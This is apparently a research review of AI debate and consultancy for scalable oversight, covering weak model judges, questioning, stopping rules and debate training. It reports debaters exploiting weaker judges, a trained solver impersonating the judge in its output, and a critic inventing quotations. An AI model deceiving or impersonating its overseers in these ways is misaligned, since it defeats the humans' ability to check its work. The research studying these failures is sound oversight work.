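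The two findings are compatible. The verification rates cover only correct verdicts, so they don't describe what the judge did when the critic misled it. A judge can also run tests and still rely on the debaters to choose them. In 35–70% of the cases where judges endorsed a faulty program, they had run only the test cases that the proposer or critic supplied.

Another result from the May paper suggests copying. The team gave the programming transcripts to a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. It scored 0.80 from the solution alone, compared with 0.66 for Qwen3.5-35B. After debate, the two judges scored 0.84 and 0.83. We would expect this if both mostly adopted the critic's opinion, although the stronger judge may have gained little from the debate because the debaters were the same model.

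Telling a weak judge to check more carefully doesn't reliably help, because the judge can get the check wrong. The original prompt for Qwen3.5-35B told it to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example itself. In some debates where both participants had correctly endorsed a program, the judge then invented a bug and overruled them. In one case it claimed that the program would overwrite the last item in a list, although the line above prevented this. When the team removed these instructions, macro-F1 after consultancy rose by 8 points and debate scores barely moved, so the advantage of debate shrank. The same change made gpt-oss-20B worse in every format, perhaps partly because it then produced more verdicts that the software couldn't read.

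The June update also added 721 to 745 mathematics problems per pairing. Debate beat consultancy for the larger Qwen pair (0.69 against 0.54) and for gpt-oss (0.75 against 0.68), but not significantly for the smaller Qwen pair. The gpt-oss judge also scored 0.75 on these problems when it saw the solution with no speeches, so debate did not help it and a consultant's defence made it worse.

### Julian Michael's objections

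Julian Michael, lead author of the New York University study of human debates, raised two objections in a comment on Elasky and colleagues' post. One is that macro-F1 could be higher after debate than after consultancy even if the judge learned nothing from the debate, because judges endorse more answers after consultancy and a more balanced mix of verdicts raises macro-F1. For example, if half of the answers are correct, a judge that endorses half of them at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50, but one that endorses 90% at random scores about 0.40.

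The team replied by calculating how much of the gain this could explain. On the programming problems, Qwen3.5-35B endorsed 79.0% of solutions after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Random judges with those endorsement rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about 1 point when the real one was 14. The team also recalculated the results with Youden's J, which is

J = (share of correct solutions endorsed) − (share of wrong solutions endorsed)

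A judge that guesses has an expected J of zero, however often it endorses. Debate had raised macro-F1 in five of the eight comparisons, and in all five it had a significantly higher J than consultancy. The reply also included the change in ordinary accuracy and in balanced accuracy, which equals (1 + J)/2.

| Debaters and task | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in balanced accuracy (points) |
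|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, logic | +10.8 | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, logic | +10.9 | +13.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, code | +7.6 | +14.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B, mathematics | +5.0 | +5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, mathematics | +2.5 | +6.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, mathematics | +1.5 | +2.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B, code | +1.3 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | +0.6 | −0.7 |

The results in the first five rows are significant on both measures, and those in the last three on neither. This seems to fully resolve the worry about macro-F1, although the gains in accuracy are mostly smaller than the headline figures.

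Michael's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a critic who may agree with the proposer is not an adversary. He called the arrangement "a scaffolded grader". Scalable oversight needs methods that still work when a capable model is trying to mislead the judge. Elasky and colleagues accept that their debates are not adversarial, and they hope to test both adversarial and non-adversarial debates under training.

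A judge that copies the critic's stance can score well when the critic is free to agree, because the stance is then useful information. In a debate with assigned sides, the opponent always disagrees, so its stance gives no information about which answer is correct, and the judge must rely on what the debaters say. A judge that did well by following an honest critic might do no better than chance in such a debate.

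### The mostly negative results of February

Elasky and Nakasako had reached a much more negative conclusion in their February 2026 post. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and did better in one. In nearly every condition, the judge did at least as well when it saw only the proposed solutions, without speeches. The judges were GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-4B, and the debaters were GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B.

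The worst results came from programming problems on which two GPT-5-mini debaters each proposed a solution. The judge, GPT-5-nano, endorsed 30% of wrong solutions without any speeches, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. When both solutions were wrong, its verdicts were right 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% after debate. Elasky and Nakasako suggested that the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right.

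The faulty tests and specifications that the team later blamed can't explain every loss. Debate lost in 11 of the 16 conditions, and eight of the 16 used ARC-AGI puzzles, which have an exact answer, so debate must have lost in at least three of the puzzle conditions. The later experiments may have gone better because they used more capable judges, but they also used different tasks and dropped the format with two proposers. The February results at least show that reading an argument between stronger models can make a weak judge less accurate.

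### People and models judging claims about science

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that people made better use of debates than most of the models tested. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft or images of black holes, and another copy argued for a false one. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate, so the researchers could see which judges changed their answer.

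The study covers 507 human decisions across five experiments, but the main result comes from 92 people who each judged a single debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). About 21% switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and 4% switched from right to wrong.

In the consultancy condition, the judge asked the questions. For the human sessions, Carro and colleagues had the judge and a consultant exchange messages over three rounds on a chat platform. The result is one of the few here about answers the judge had requested, and it is not encouraging. The 80 judges' accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

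The comparison with debate doesn't isolate the effect of asking questions, because the judges in consultancy also had no opponent to help them. The people who read debates started ten points lower, so they had more errors to correct. The final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% are also not significantly different in groups of this size.

Debate had mixed effects on language model judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, a significant gain, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these models probably knew many of the facts from their training data, so they had less to learn from a debate than the people did. The gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and the stronger judges was also fairly narrow.

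Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model that also judged consultancies. Its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after it questioned the consultant (p = 0.041). In a further test, Carro and colleagues instructed it to start from either a true or a false general belief about the topic. With the true belief, its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% after consultancy, and with the false belief, it rose from 11% to 21%. In both cases, the model moved towards whatever the consultant was arguing, despite asking questions.

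After debate, these judges tended to move further towards the belief they had started with. The effect was clearest when the final question was about a related subtopic that the debate had not covered. Accuracy on those questions rose from 89% to 96% for judges with the true belief and fell from 15% to 6% for those with the false belief. The prompt may have contributed, because it instructed the judge to answer from its assigned perspective but also to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, as the accuracy of its judges with a false belief rose from 4% to 20% after debate.

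### What would carry over to answers the judge requests

A judge needs the same skill to check an argument whether or not it asked for the argument. If gpt-oss-20B can't correctly trace a three-line program when the critic names the failing input, it probably won't do better when it has requested that input itself. Asking also lets the debater choose the evidence. A judge that asks the proposer for test cases will get ones that the program passes, and judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiments often ran only those.

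Requested answers could work better for two reasons. A question can reduce the judge's task to something it can check. Deciding whether a whole program is correct is hard, but working out what it prints for n = 0 takes only a few steps. The judge also has to decide what is in doubt before it can write a question, which may make it less likely to only summarise both sides. Elasky and colleagues make a similar suggestion for judges that only read: have them name the strongest check that would separate the two positions before giving a verdict.

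On the other hand, a judge might trust an answer more because it appears to settle the judge's own doubt. Carro and colleagues' human judges became more confident, which fits this, but a persuasive consultant could have had the same effect even if the judges had asked no questions.

Researchers could separate these effects by showing the same reply to two copies of a judge, one that had asked the question and one that had not. In some debates they would replace a true reply with a plausible false one. If the copy that asked was better at telling true replies from false ones, asking would have made it a better checker. If it accepted both kinds more readily, asking would have made it easier to mislead.

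## When the judge should end the debate

A judge that can ask questions must also decide when to end the debate. Stopping early saves computing power and gives a dishonest debater fewer chances to confuse the judge, but the judge may miss a reply that would have changed its mind. Michael and colleagues let human judges decide when to stop, and lowered their scores for each extra round. A language model judge could use a sequential test, a method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for deciding when to stop collecting data.

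### A test with independent replies

Suppose the judge starts at even odds between two answers, and after each question it decides which answer the reply supports. If a reply supports the correct answer with probability q, regardless of the earlier replies, it multiplies the odds on the answer it supports by q/(1 − q). Replies on opposite sides cancel out, so only the net lead k matters:

odds = (q / (1 − q))ᵏ

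The judge stops when one answer reaches 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1. If replies are right 60% of the time, each one multiplies the odds by 1.5. A lead of five gives odds of only 7.6, so the judge needs a lead of six. If replies are right 80% of the time, the multiplier is 4, and a lead of two gives odds of 16. Writing r for q/(1 − q), the average number of exchanges is

N = k/(2q − 1) × (rᵏ − 1)/(rᵏ + 1)

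This comes to about 25 exchanges with 60% replies and three with 80% replies.

In practice the judge has to estimate how reliable the replies are, and its estimate may be wrong.

| Replies are right | Judge assumes | Stops at a lead of | Judge's confidence | Actual accuracy | Average exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 6 | 92% | 92% | 25 |
| 80% | 80% | 2 | 94% | 94% | 3 |
| 60% | 80% | 2 | 94% | 69% | 4 |
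| 50% | 80% | 2 | 94% | 50% | 4 |
| 80% | 60% | 6 | 92% | over 99.9% | 10 |

A judge wastes time if it underestimates how informative the replies are, and gets answers wrong if it overestimates this. A judge that overestimates can't detect its error from the length of the debate, because taking four exchanges when it expected three is not unusual. A confidence threshold is therefore useful only if the judge is well calibrated, meaning that it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence.

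The 90% threshold is arbitrary, and a penalty for each round can replace it. Michael and colleagues' rule subtracted 0.05 per round from a logarithmic score, under which the expected benefit of a reply is the information it carries, in bits. At even odds, a reply that favors the correct side 80% of the time carries 0.28 bits, while one that does so 60% of the time carries only 0.03. With 80% replies, the judge should therefore continue until one side leads by three replies, when it is 98% sure. With 60% replies, it should ask no questions, because the expected benefit of the first reply is smaller than the penalty.

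### Overconfidence and repeated evidence

Language models may be poorly suited to this test. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo was consistently overconfident when it judged the transcripts from their human trials, whereas the human judges were underconfident. It sometimes reversed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, yet remained more than 98% confident. Carro and colleagues found that people's most confident verdicts after a debate were more reliable than their other verdicts. Newer models may be better calibrated than GPT-4-Turbo, but an experimenter should check this before letting a model end the debate at 90% confidence. The simplest correction is to run debates on questions with known answers, measure how often the judge is right at each level of confidence, and use those rates instead of the confidence it reports.

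Replies in a real debate are also not independent. Khan and colleagues list repeated quotations as a common fault in the debates that human judges got wrong. Two replies that rest on the same passage amount to one piece of evidence, but a judge that counts both will reach a lead of two and stop. If each reply favors the correct answer 80% of the time, the judge will then be 94% confident but only 80% accurate.

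The damage from ordinary correlation between successive observations may be modest. Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, simulated a sequential test with a target error rate of 5%. The test wrongly declared 1.5% of unsettled debates settled when observations were independent, and 6.5% when their correlation was 0.6. But a dishonest debater can do more damage than random correlation by choosing replies to mislead the judge. Any limit on the judge's error must therefore hold after every possible history of the dialogue, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Measuring the average reliability of replies does not establish such a limit.

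### What happens when debates get longer

Most oversight experiments fix the number of rounds in advance, often at three. With 60% replies, a calibrated judge can't become 90% sure in three rounds, because even three replies on the same side leave it only 77% sure. If it goes with the majority of the three, it will be right 65% of the time, up from 60% after one reply. An experiment with 400 questions would fail to detect this gain about half the time, even if it used the same questions for both lengths. With 80% replies, accuracy would rise from 80% to 90%, which is much easier to detect.

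Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds on 400 questions. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. With more rounds, GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate, while GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate. The team still used three rounds in its main experiments, because a debater needed at least three to criticise its opponent in round two and defend itself in round three. They also wanted to avoid a problem Michael and colleagues had seen, where human judges sometimes ended the debate too early.

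These results don't fit the model of independent replies. If GPT-4-Turbo had reached 76% accuracy from three such replies, it should have scored about 68% after the first. It did about as well after one round as after three, so the later rounds probably added little new evidence. GPT-3.5-Turbo's decline is a bigger problem for the independence model, because extra replies that are right more often than not can't make a judge less accurate if it weighs them properly. Khan and colleagues think weaker judges fail to deliberate well as the transcript grows. Such a judge may do better to stop early, even when it is unsure.

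In consultancy, by contrast, accuracy rose as the rounds continued. The judge questioned the consultant between rounds, and Khan and colleagues suggest that this made the judge less deferential. The result is a rare sign that a model judge benefits from prolonging an exchange in which it takes part. However, the judge also saw more argument in the longer consultancies, so the questions may not have caused the improvement.

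It did not recur in a broader study either. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. They cut both debate and consultancy from three turns to one and found no significant effect on judge accuracy. They call this "a mildly negative sign" for debate as a training method, but add that trained debaters might learn to use later rounds better.

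Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, leaving only the proposer's solution and the critic's opening statement. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94–99% of cases. They therefore recommend a shorter procedure of one answer, one critique and one verdict when the aim is only to label solutions. This probably depends on the critic being free to agree with the proposer, because a judge that mostly copies the critic's opinion doesn't need rebuttals. When debaters have assigned sides, the judge may need more of the debate.

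### Rebuttals under optimisation

Later rounds may matter more when the debaters are strongly optimized to win. In July 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a research group, published a study that used best-of-n selection as a low-compute substitute for training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, read each exchange and estimated how likely the solution was to be correct. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the proposer submitted the highest-scoring of n solutions, with a larger n representing stronger optimization.

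On ten programming questions, selecting solutions without a critic made the judge more favourable but the solutions less accurate, so the selection was exploiting the judge's mistakes. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Giving the proposer an equivalent amount of extra thinking did not produce the same gain. Rebuttals also helped on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but made results worse on formal mathematical proofs. The main analysis used only 28 questions in total, though 30 randomly chosen questions showed similar trends.

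This doesn't contradict Elasky and colleagues, who measured whether the judge's verdicts on ordinary solutions were right. Arcadia Alignment instead measured how many of the solutions selected to please the judge were right. Rebuttals might rarely change the verdict on an ordinary solution but still help against one chosen because it fools the judge.

Training results provide some support for this. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve mathematics problems and criticise solutions, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. When they weakened the judge further, the model learned to exploit it sooner, but an extra round of debate could compensate for this. A judge that learned from ordinary debates to stop early might therefore cut the rounds that would protect it during training.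 The judge did not ask questions or choose the debate's length in either study.

### Why fixed lengths do not test a stopping rule

Comparing one-round with three-round debates shows which length is better if every debate must be equally long. A judge with a stopping rule could end some debates after one round and let others run for ten. Suppose each reply independently favors the correct answer 80% of the time. A judge that stops when one answer leads by two replies uses 2.9 exchanges on average and is right 94% of the time, compared with 90% for a judge that always uses three. The adaptive judge makes about 40% fewer errors with almost the same average length because it spends more exchanges on debates where the replies conflict.

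Average accuracy can also stay the same when extra rounds change individual verdicts. Suppose two more rounds correct 10% of verdicts and make another 10% wrong. A judge that could tell which debates the extra rounds would help would gain 10 percentage points by continuing only those. Khan and colleagues and the 2024 Kenton study report how length affects average accuracy, so their results don't rule out such a gain.

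The comparison by Elasky and colleagues is more informative because it tracks individual verdicts. When a judge calls a solution correct in one version and incorrect in the other, exactly one verdict is right. The two versions were about equally accurate overall, so each was probably right in about half of the disagreements. Disagreements made up 1–6% of cases, so a judge that always knew when to skip the rebuttals would have gained only about 0.5 to 3 percentage points in these debates.

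This limit doesn't apply to a judge that asks questions, since its doubts would determine the topic of the next round. It also doesn't apply when the debaters know that the judge may stop at any moment. They would then have a reason to present their best evidence first, which would help an honest debater with a decisive quotation, but also a dishonest one whose case looks good until someone examines it.

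### Model judges that end debates

No published experiment appears to have let a weaker model decide when to end a debate between two stronger models with assigned answers. The reviewing model in Zhang and colleagues' simulations could end the exchange, but it faced only one speaker.

Model judges have also ended debates in research on multi-agent debate, which has a different purpose. Several models propose answers, criticise one another and revise their own answers to reach a better final answer, and usually none of them has to defend a falsehood. According to *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025), Liang and colleagues had a judge make the final decision after up to five rounds. A single judge provides a clear way to end the debate, according to the review, but exposes the result to that judge's biases.

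Morandi used Wald's test to save computing power. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro debated, and after each round another instance of Claude Opus 4.6 scored how closely their answers agreed, from 0 to 1. The test adds up

log(f₁(s) / f₀(s))

for each score s, where f₁ describes the scores in debates that end with a correct answer and f₀ those in debates that end with a wrong one. It stops when the total rises above 2.94 or falls below −2.94, and otherwise after eight rounds. This is the same calculation as in the earlier example, except that some replies count for more than others.

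| | Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean agreement score, final answer correct | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Mean agreement score, final answer wrong | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Average rounds with the test | 1.01 | 7.99 |
| Accuracy with the test | 97.0% | 94.2% |
| Accuracy after five fixed rounds | 99.0% | 93.8% |
| Accuracy of a vote without debate | 99.0% | 94.4% |

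On the multiple-choice questions, the models agreed as strongly on wrong answers as on right ones, so the test had no basis for stopping the debate. None of the differences in accuracy within either task is statistically significant, and a vote without debate did as well as any debate. Morandi fitted the scores on only 40 questions per task. At 99% accuracy, 40 mathematics questions should produce at most one or two wrong answers, so the 0.38 probably comes from very few debates. To calibrate its judge, an oversight experiment would need many more examples of failure, and it couldn't use agreement as its signal if the debaters had to disagree.

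In *Meta-Moderator*, Hu, Wan and colleagues (2026) instead trained a moderator to decide when to end the debate. After each round, the moderator either continued the debate or stopped it and gave a final answer, with a maximum of five rounds. Before training, it often used nearly all five. Training substantially reduced the number of rounds, while still allowing more for harder questions. To see whether better stopping explained the gain in accuracy, the team tested the trained moderator's stopping decisions and final answers separately, with Llama-3.1-8B in every role.

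| Questions | Prompted judge | Trained stopping, prompted judge | Three fixed rounds, trained verdict | Trained stopping and verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.0% | 80.4% | 81.8% | 83.8% |
| MATH500 | 33.6% | 33.6% | 28.0% | 35.8% |
| StrategyQA | 63.0% | 66.8% | 62.0% | 72.0% |
| MMLU | 62.0% | 62.2% | 63.6% | 67.2% |
| AMC | 25.3% | 27.7% | 24.1% | 27.7% |

Using only the trained stopping made little difference except on StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning. The two skills worked better together, perhaps because the moderator had learned to stop when it could give a good verdict. A smaller moderator, Llama-3.2-3B, also beat a prompted judge on three of the five question sets when it supervised the 8B debaters. This suggests that a weaker model can learn when to stop a debate, at least when the debaters are trying to find the right answer.

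Hu and colleagues trained the moderator by rewarding it for stopping once at least one debater had proposed the correct answer, and for continuing otherwise. This would not work when each possible answer is assigned to a debater, because the correct answer is present from the start and the judge would learn to stop immediately. An oversight judge would instead have to learn whether another round is likely to improve its own verdict, using debates in which one side is trying to mislead it.

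## Whether questioning helps more as debaters outgrow the judge

Supporters of the interactive judge can accept that questions have not helped so far and still argue that they will help later. A judge that can nearly solve a problem alone gains little from asking about it. As debaters become more capable, they may skip steps that the judge can't fill in, which gives the judge more to ask about. The objection is that a judge that understands less of the debate also asks worse questions and is less able to check the replies.

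Let g be the gap in ability between the debaters and the judge. The benefit of questioning at that gap is

B(g) = A_int(g) − A_pas(g)

where A_int is the accuracy of a judge that asks questions and A_pas is the accuracy of the same judge when it only reads. The claim is that B grows as g increases, or at least doesn't shrink.

Testing whether questioning helps more as the capability gap between debaters and judge widens requires at least four measurements of the judge's accuracy, with and without questions at both a small gap and a large one. Khan and colleagues came closest to running this test, but they used GPT-4-Turbo both to ask all the questions and to play the debaters, so the questioner was never weaker than the debaters.

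An experimenter can widen the gap between judge and debaters by weakening the judge or by strengthening the debaters, and the effects may differ. A weaker judge will probably ask worse questions. If only the debaters improve, the judge's questions are as good as before, but honest debaters answer them better and dishonest ones lie more convincingly. Real oversight will look more like the second case, but most of the available experiments vary the judge.

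### The share of the gap recovered

Researchers often report how much of the distance between an unaided judge and a fully informed one a procedure closes:

share = (A_debate − A_alone) / (A_full − A_alone)

In Khan and colleagues' experiments, model judges scored 48% alone, 75.6% after debate and 92.5% when they could read the story (A_full). Debate therefore closed 27.6 of the 44.5 points between the lowest and highest scores, or about 62% of the gap. When the debaters have greater capability than the judge instead of more information, their own accuracy can serve as A_full.

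Questions add B/(A_full − A_alone) to this share. A benefit of 3 points adds 30 percentage points to the share when the gap is 10 points, but only 7.5 when the gap is 40 points. The benefit can therefore stay constant in points while closing a smaller share of the gap. A study of the scaling claim should report both figures. The share is also unreliable when the gap is small, because a sampling error of 2 points is half of a 4-point gap.

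In their June update, Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate beats consultancy only when the judge is above some threshold of capability, so a wider gap between debaters and judge doesn't always make debate more useful. If questioning has a similar threshold, its benefit can't keep growing as the judge gets weaker.

### Nine tasks and four judges

In 2024 Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a much broader comparison of judges. They had Gemini Pro 1.5 argue and used Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 as judges. They reduced every question in the nine tasks to two possible answers.

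Three tasks had an information gap: the familiar story questions, yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and graduate-level science questions for which only the debaters saw an expert's explanation. Five others, in which everyone saw the same material, covered school mathematics, formal logic, general knowledge, common misconceptions, and the same science questions without the explanation. The ninth task combined text with images, and only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge it.

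Each judge answered under three conditions: directly, after reading a three-round debate, and after questioning a consultant for three rounds. The consultant argued every question twice, once for each answer.

| Judge | Debate against direct answering, information gap | Debate against direct answering, same material |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
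| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

When everyone saw the same material, the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, and the judge as strong as the debaters both did worse with debate. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments. They consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most relevant judges for scalable oversight, and debate helped those two little or not at all.

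Carro and colleagues see a similar pattern among their own model judges and suggest that debate works best at intermediate gaps. They call this tentative because they didn't vary the gap directly. Their human judges don't clearly fit the pattern, since people presumably faced the widest gap and still benefited. If questioning behaves like debate, its benefit would rise and then fall as the judge weakens, and the scaling claim would hold only up to a certain gap.

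Debate also beat consultancy on all of the tasks, although the main text and an appendix are inconsistent about whether the difference was significant for images. The judge asked questions in consultancy and only read in debate, but the number of speakers also differed, so this result isn't clear evidence against questioning.

| | Judge only reads | Judge asks questions |
|---|---|---|
| One speaker | Not tested | Consultancy |
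| Two speakers | Debate | Not tested |

Suppose that an opponent adds O points to judge accuracy, that questions add Q, and that the two effects are additive. Debate's lead over consultancy is then O − Q. A lead of 10 points could mean that O is 10 and Q is 0, that O is 15 and Q is 5, or that O is 5 and Q is −5, in which case questions lower accuracy. If the lead changed with the judge's strength, we still couldn't tell which effect had changed.

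Kenton and colleagues left out interactive debate because Khan and colleagues had found no improvement from it. That was a reasonable way to save effort, but their study was the best suited to test whether a judge's questions help more as debaters become more capable than the judge.

### What questions could have fixed

Other results suggest that a weaker judge can fail to follow an argument even when it has the information it needs. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had misjudged, half of them on logic and half on common misconceptions. In 11 of the 12 logic debates the judge made a logical error, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw. In those cases, asking for more information would probably have made the debater repeat itself. A question could have helped only by getting the debater to break the argument into steps the judge could follow.

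In six of the 12 failures on misconceptions, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose the reading that helped its case. A judge could ask both debaters which reading they are using, but only if it notices the ambiguity. The strongest of the four judges made these errors, and weaker judges probably make more reasoning mistakes.

Telling judges to reason step by step before the verdict either made no significant difference or lowered their accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this led weaker judges to follow their own reasoning and ignore better reasoning from the debaters. Writing a question also requires the judge to work out its own view partway through the debate, so it might lower accuracy for the same reason, though nobody has tested this.

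The team also varied the debaters, using one-round debates between models of different strengths. More persuasive debaters led to slightly higher judge accuracy on tasks with an information gap. The debaters' strength made less difference when the judge and debaters saw the same material. This is mildly encouraging for debate as models improve, but the judge again only read the debates and did not question the debaters.

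### Debaters who look for the crux themselves

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, did find a benefit that appeared only with the weakest judges. They took 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. In debate, each model had to defend its original answer. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depended on, and each could then keep its answer or adopt the other's. After at most five turns, a weaker judge read the exchange.

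With GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B as judges, accuracy averaged 62.1% after disagreement resolution and 49.2% after debate. For one pair of debaters, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the team added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the three judges by their unaided performance on each set of questions. Disagreement resolution did better than debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but did worse by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the stronger ones.

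This resembles what the scaling claim predicts, since a good question from the judge would also direct the debaters to the crux. But the judges asked no questions and had little influence on the result. The models ended up agreeing in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini then accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on which answer the debaters settled on. Always choosing the better model's answer in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than disagreement resolution.

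Debate was also easy to beat here, because picking one of the two answers at random would have scored 50%. A procedure that makes the judge's own judgement unnecessary helps a weak judge but hurts a stronger one. The procedure wouldn't be safe with dishonest models, since they could agree on a falsehood. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models mostly follow instructions and reason reliably, and they leave it to future work to study what an active judge might add.

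### Training debaters against a weaker judge

None of these comparisons used debaters trained to win in front of the judge. In 2024 Arnesen and colleagues reported the first debate training that improved judge accuracy, using the story questions with assigned sides. They expect verdicts to become more accurate as debaters improve, as long as skill at refuting arguments keeps pace with skill at making them. Questions might help if refutation fell behind, because the judge could ask for the rebuttal that the opponent had failed to give.

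No published training experiment appears to have let the judge question the debaters. In 2023, Anthropic planned a dialogue that would have done so, but its first experiments used a judge that only read.

The closest evidence comes from the 2026 training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, in which one model played both solver and critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the fraction r of votes in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r, apart from penalties for breaking format and length rules.

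Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of its solutions included comments written as if they came from the judge or a critic. With a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the reward came from the known correct answers. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the other two training methods (2.1 of 4.7 percentage points). Because this gap is between ways of training the solver, the figure isn't comparable with the 62% for Khan and colleagues' judges.

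The extra round that made up for a weaker judge was a reply from the solver to the critic. The weaker judge was the same model as the ordinary judge, with its hidden reasoning turned off and its response limited to fewer than fifty words. In preliminary runs with the ordinary judge, the reply brought no further advantage. The reply therefore helped the weaker judge more, which is the best support so far for the idea behind the scaling claim. But the extra turn was a debater's reply rather than a question from the judge, and turning off a judge's reasoning is different from giving it debaters more capable than it is.

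### Whether questions would make the judge easier to exploit

There are two reasons to think questions could protect a judge during training. First, a critic may be able to identify the right answer without being able to convey it. When Kenton and colleagues gave the critic correct labels, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. The judge's questions would show the critic which points remain in doubt.

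The other reason is that questions could make better use of the critic's limited space. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long text. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited the critic to 150 words, which they acknowledge is too few to explain some subtle errors. A judge could grant extra words for a particular point while keeping the general limit.

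On the other hand, training gives the debaters many chances to learn how a fixed judge behaves. If the judge tends to ask the same questions, the debaters will learn to answer them in their opening statements. Honest debaters would then provide useful information without being asked, but dishonest ones would have prepared their answers too. Questions that helped at the start of training might add nothing by the end.

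The debaters' behaviour in these experiments is also discouraging. With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. A critic that does this unprompted would probably also do it when questioned. The solver also imitated the judge, which would be harder to spot in a transcript containing real messages from the judge, unless software labelled each speaker.

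Telling debaters to answer questions honestly is unlikely to be enough. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the critic was rewarded for winning, and late in training it rarely conceded. In concurrent work that Kenton and colleagues describe, training on easier mathematics problems made the solver more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

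Questions from a weak, fixed judge seem more likely to help the debaters exploit it, because the debaters can adapt to the questions but the judge can't adapt to the replies. Training the judge alongside the debaters might change this.

### Why accuracy alone is the wrong measure

In training, what matters is how much more reward a model gets for arguing for the truth than for arguing for a falsehood:

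D = (average reward when its answer is true) − (average reward when its answer is false)

If two debaters have assigned sides and the winner gets 1 and the loser 0, a judge with accuracy a gives D = a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1, so accuracy and D each determine the other. This relation can fail when a model chooses its own answer.

In 2024 Kenton and colleagues also examined consultants that argued for the answer they would have chosen themselves. When everyone saw the same material, the consultant chose correctly on 84% of questions. A judge that always agreed with the consultant would also be 84% accurate, but D would be zero, because the consultant would earn the same reward for right and wrong answers. In the study, right and wrong consultants convinced the judges about equally.

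When an opponent argued for the other answer, judges caught many more of the model's wrong choices but accepted fewer of its right ones. On tasks with an information gap, judges were less accurate overall than they were after consultancy. Judged on accuracy alone, consultancy would be the better method for those tasks, even though it gives the model less reason to choose the right answer.

This problem gets worse as the gap between debaters and judge widens. Stronger models are right more often, so a judge that always agrees with them becomes more accurate but still catches none of their errors. If asking questions makes a judge more trusting, it could raise the judge's accuracy while lowering D. A comparison of interactive and passive judges should therefore report how often each rejects a wrong answer that the model chose for itself.

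### An experiment that would decide the question

A direct test would use debaters with assigned sides and four judges of increasing strength, all weaker than the debaters. Every judge would face the same test questions under four conditions. In the first, the judge would only read the debate. In the other three, the debaters would also answer questions between rounds. These would come from the judge itself, from a model as strong as the debaters, or from a fixed list of generic questions that suit almost any debate, such as a request for the strongest evidence. Turn lengths would be the same in every condition.

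| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Generic questions against none | Whether any request for more evidence helps |
| Judge's own questions against generic ones | Whether it helps that the judge knows what it doubts |
| Stronger model's questions against the judge's own | How much accuracy the judge's poor questions cost |

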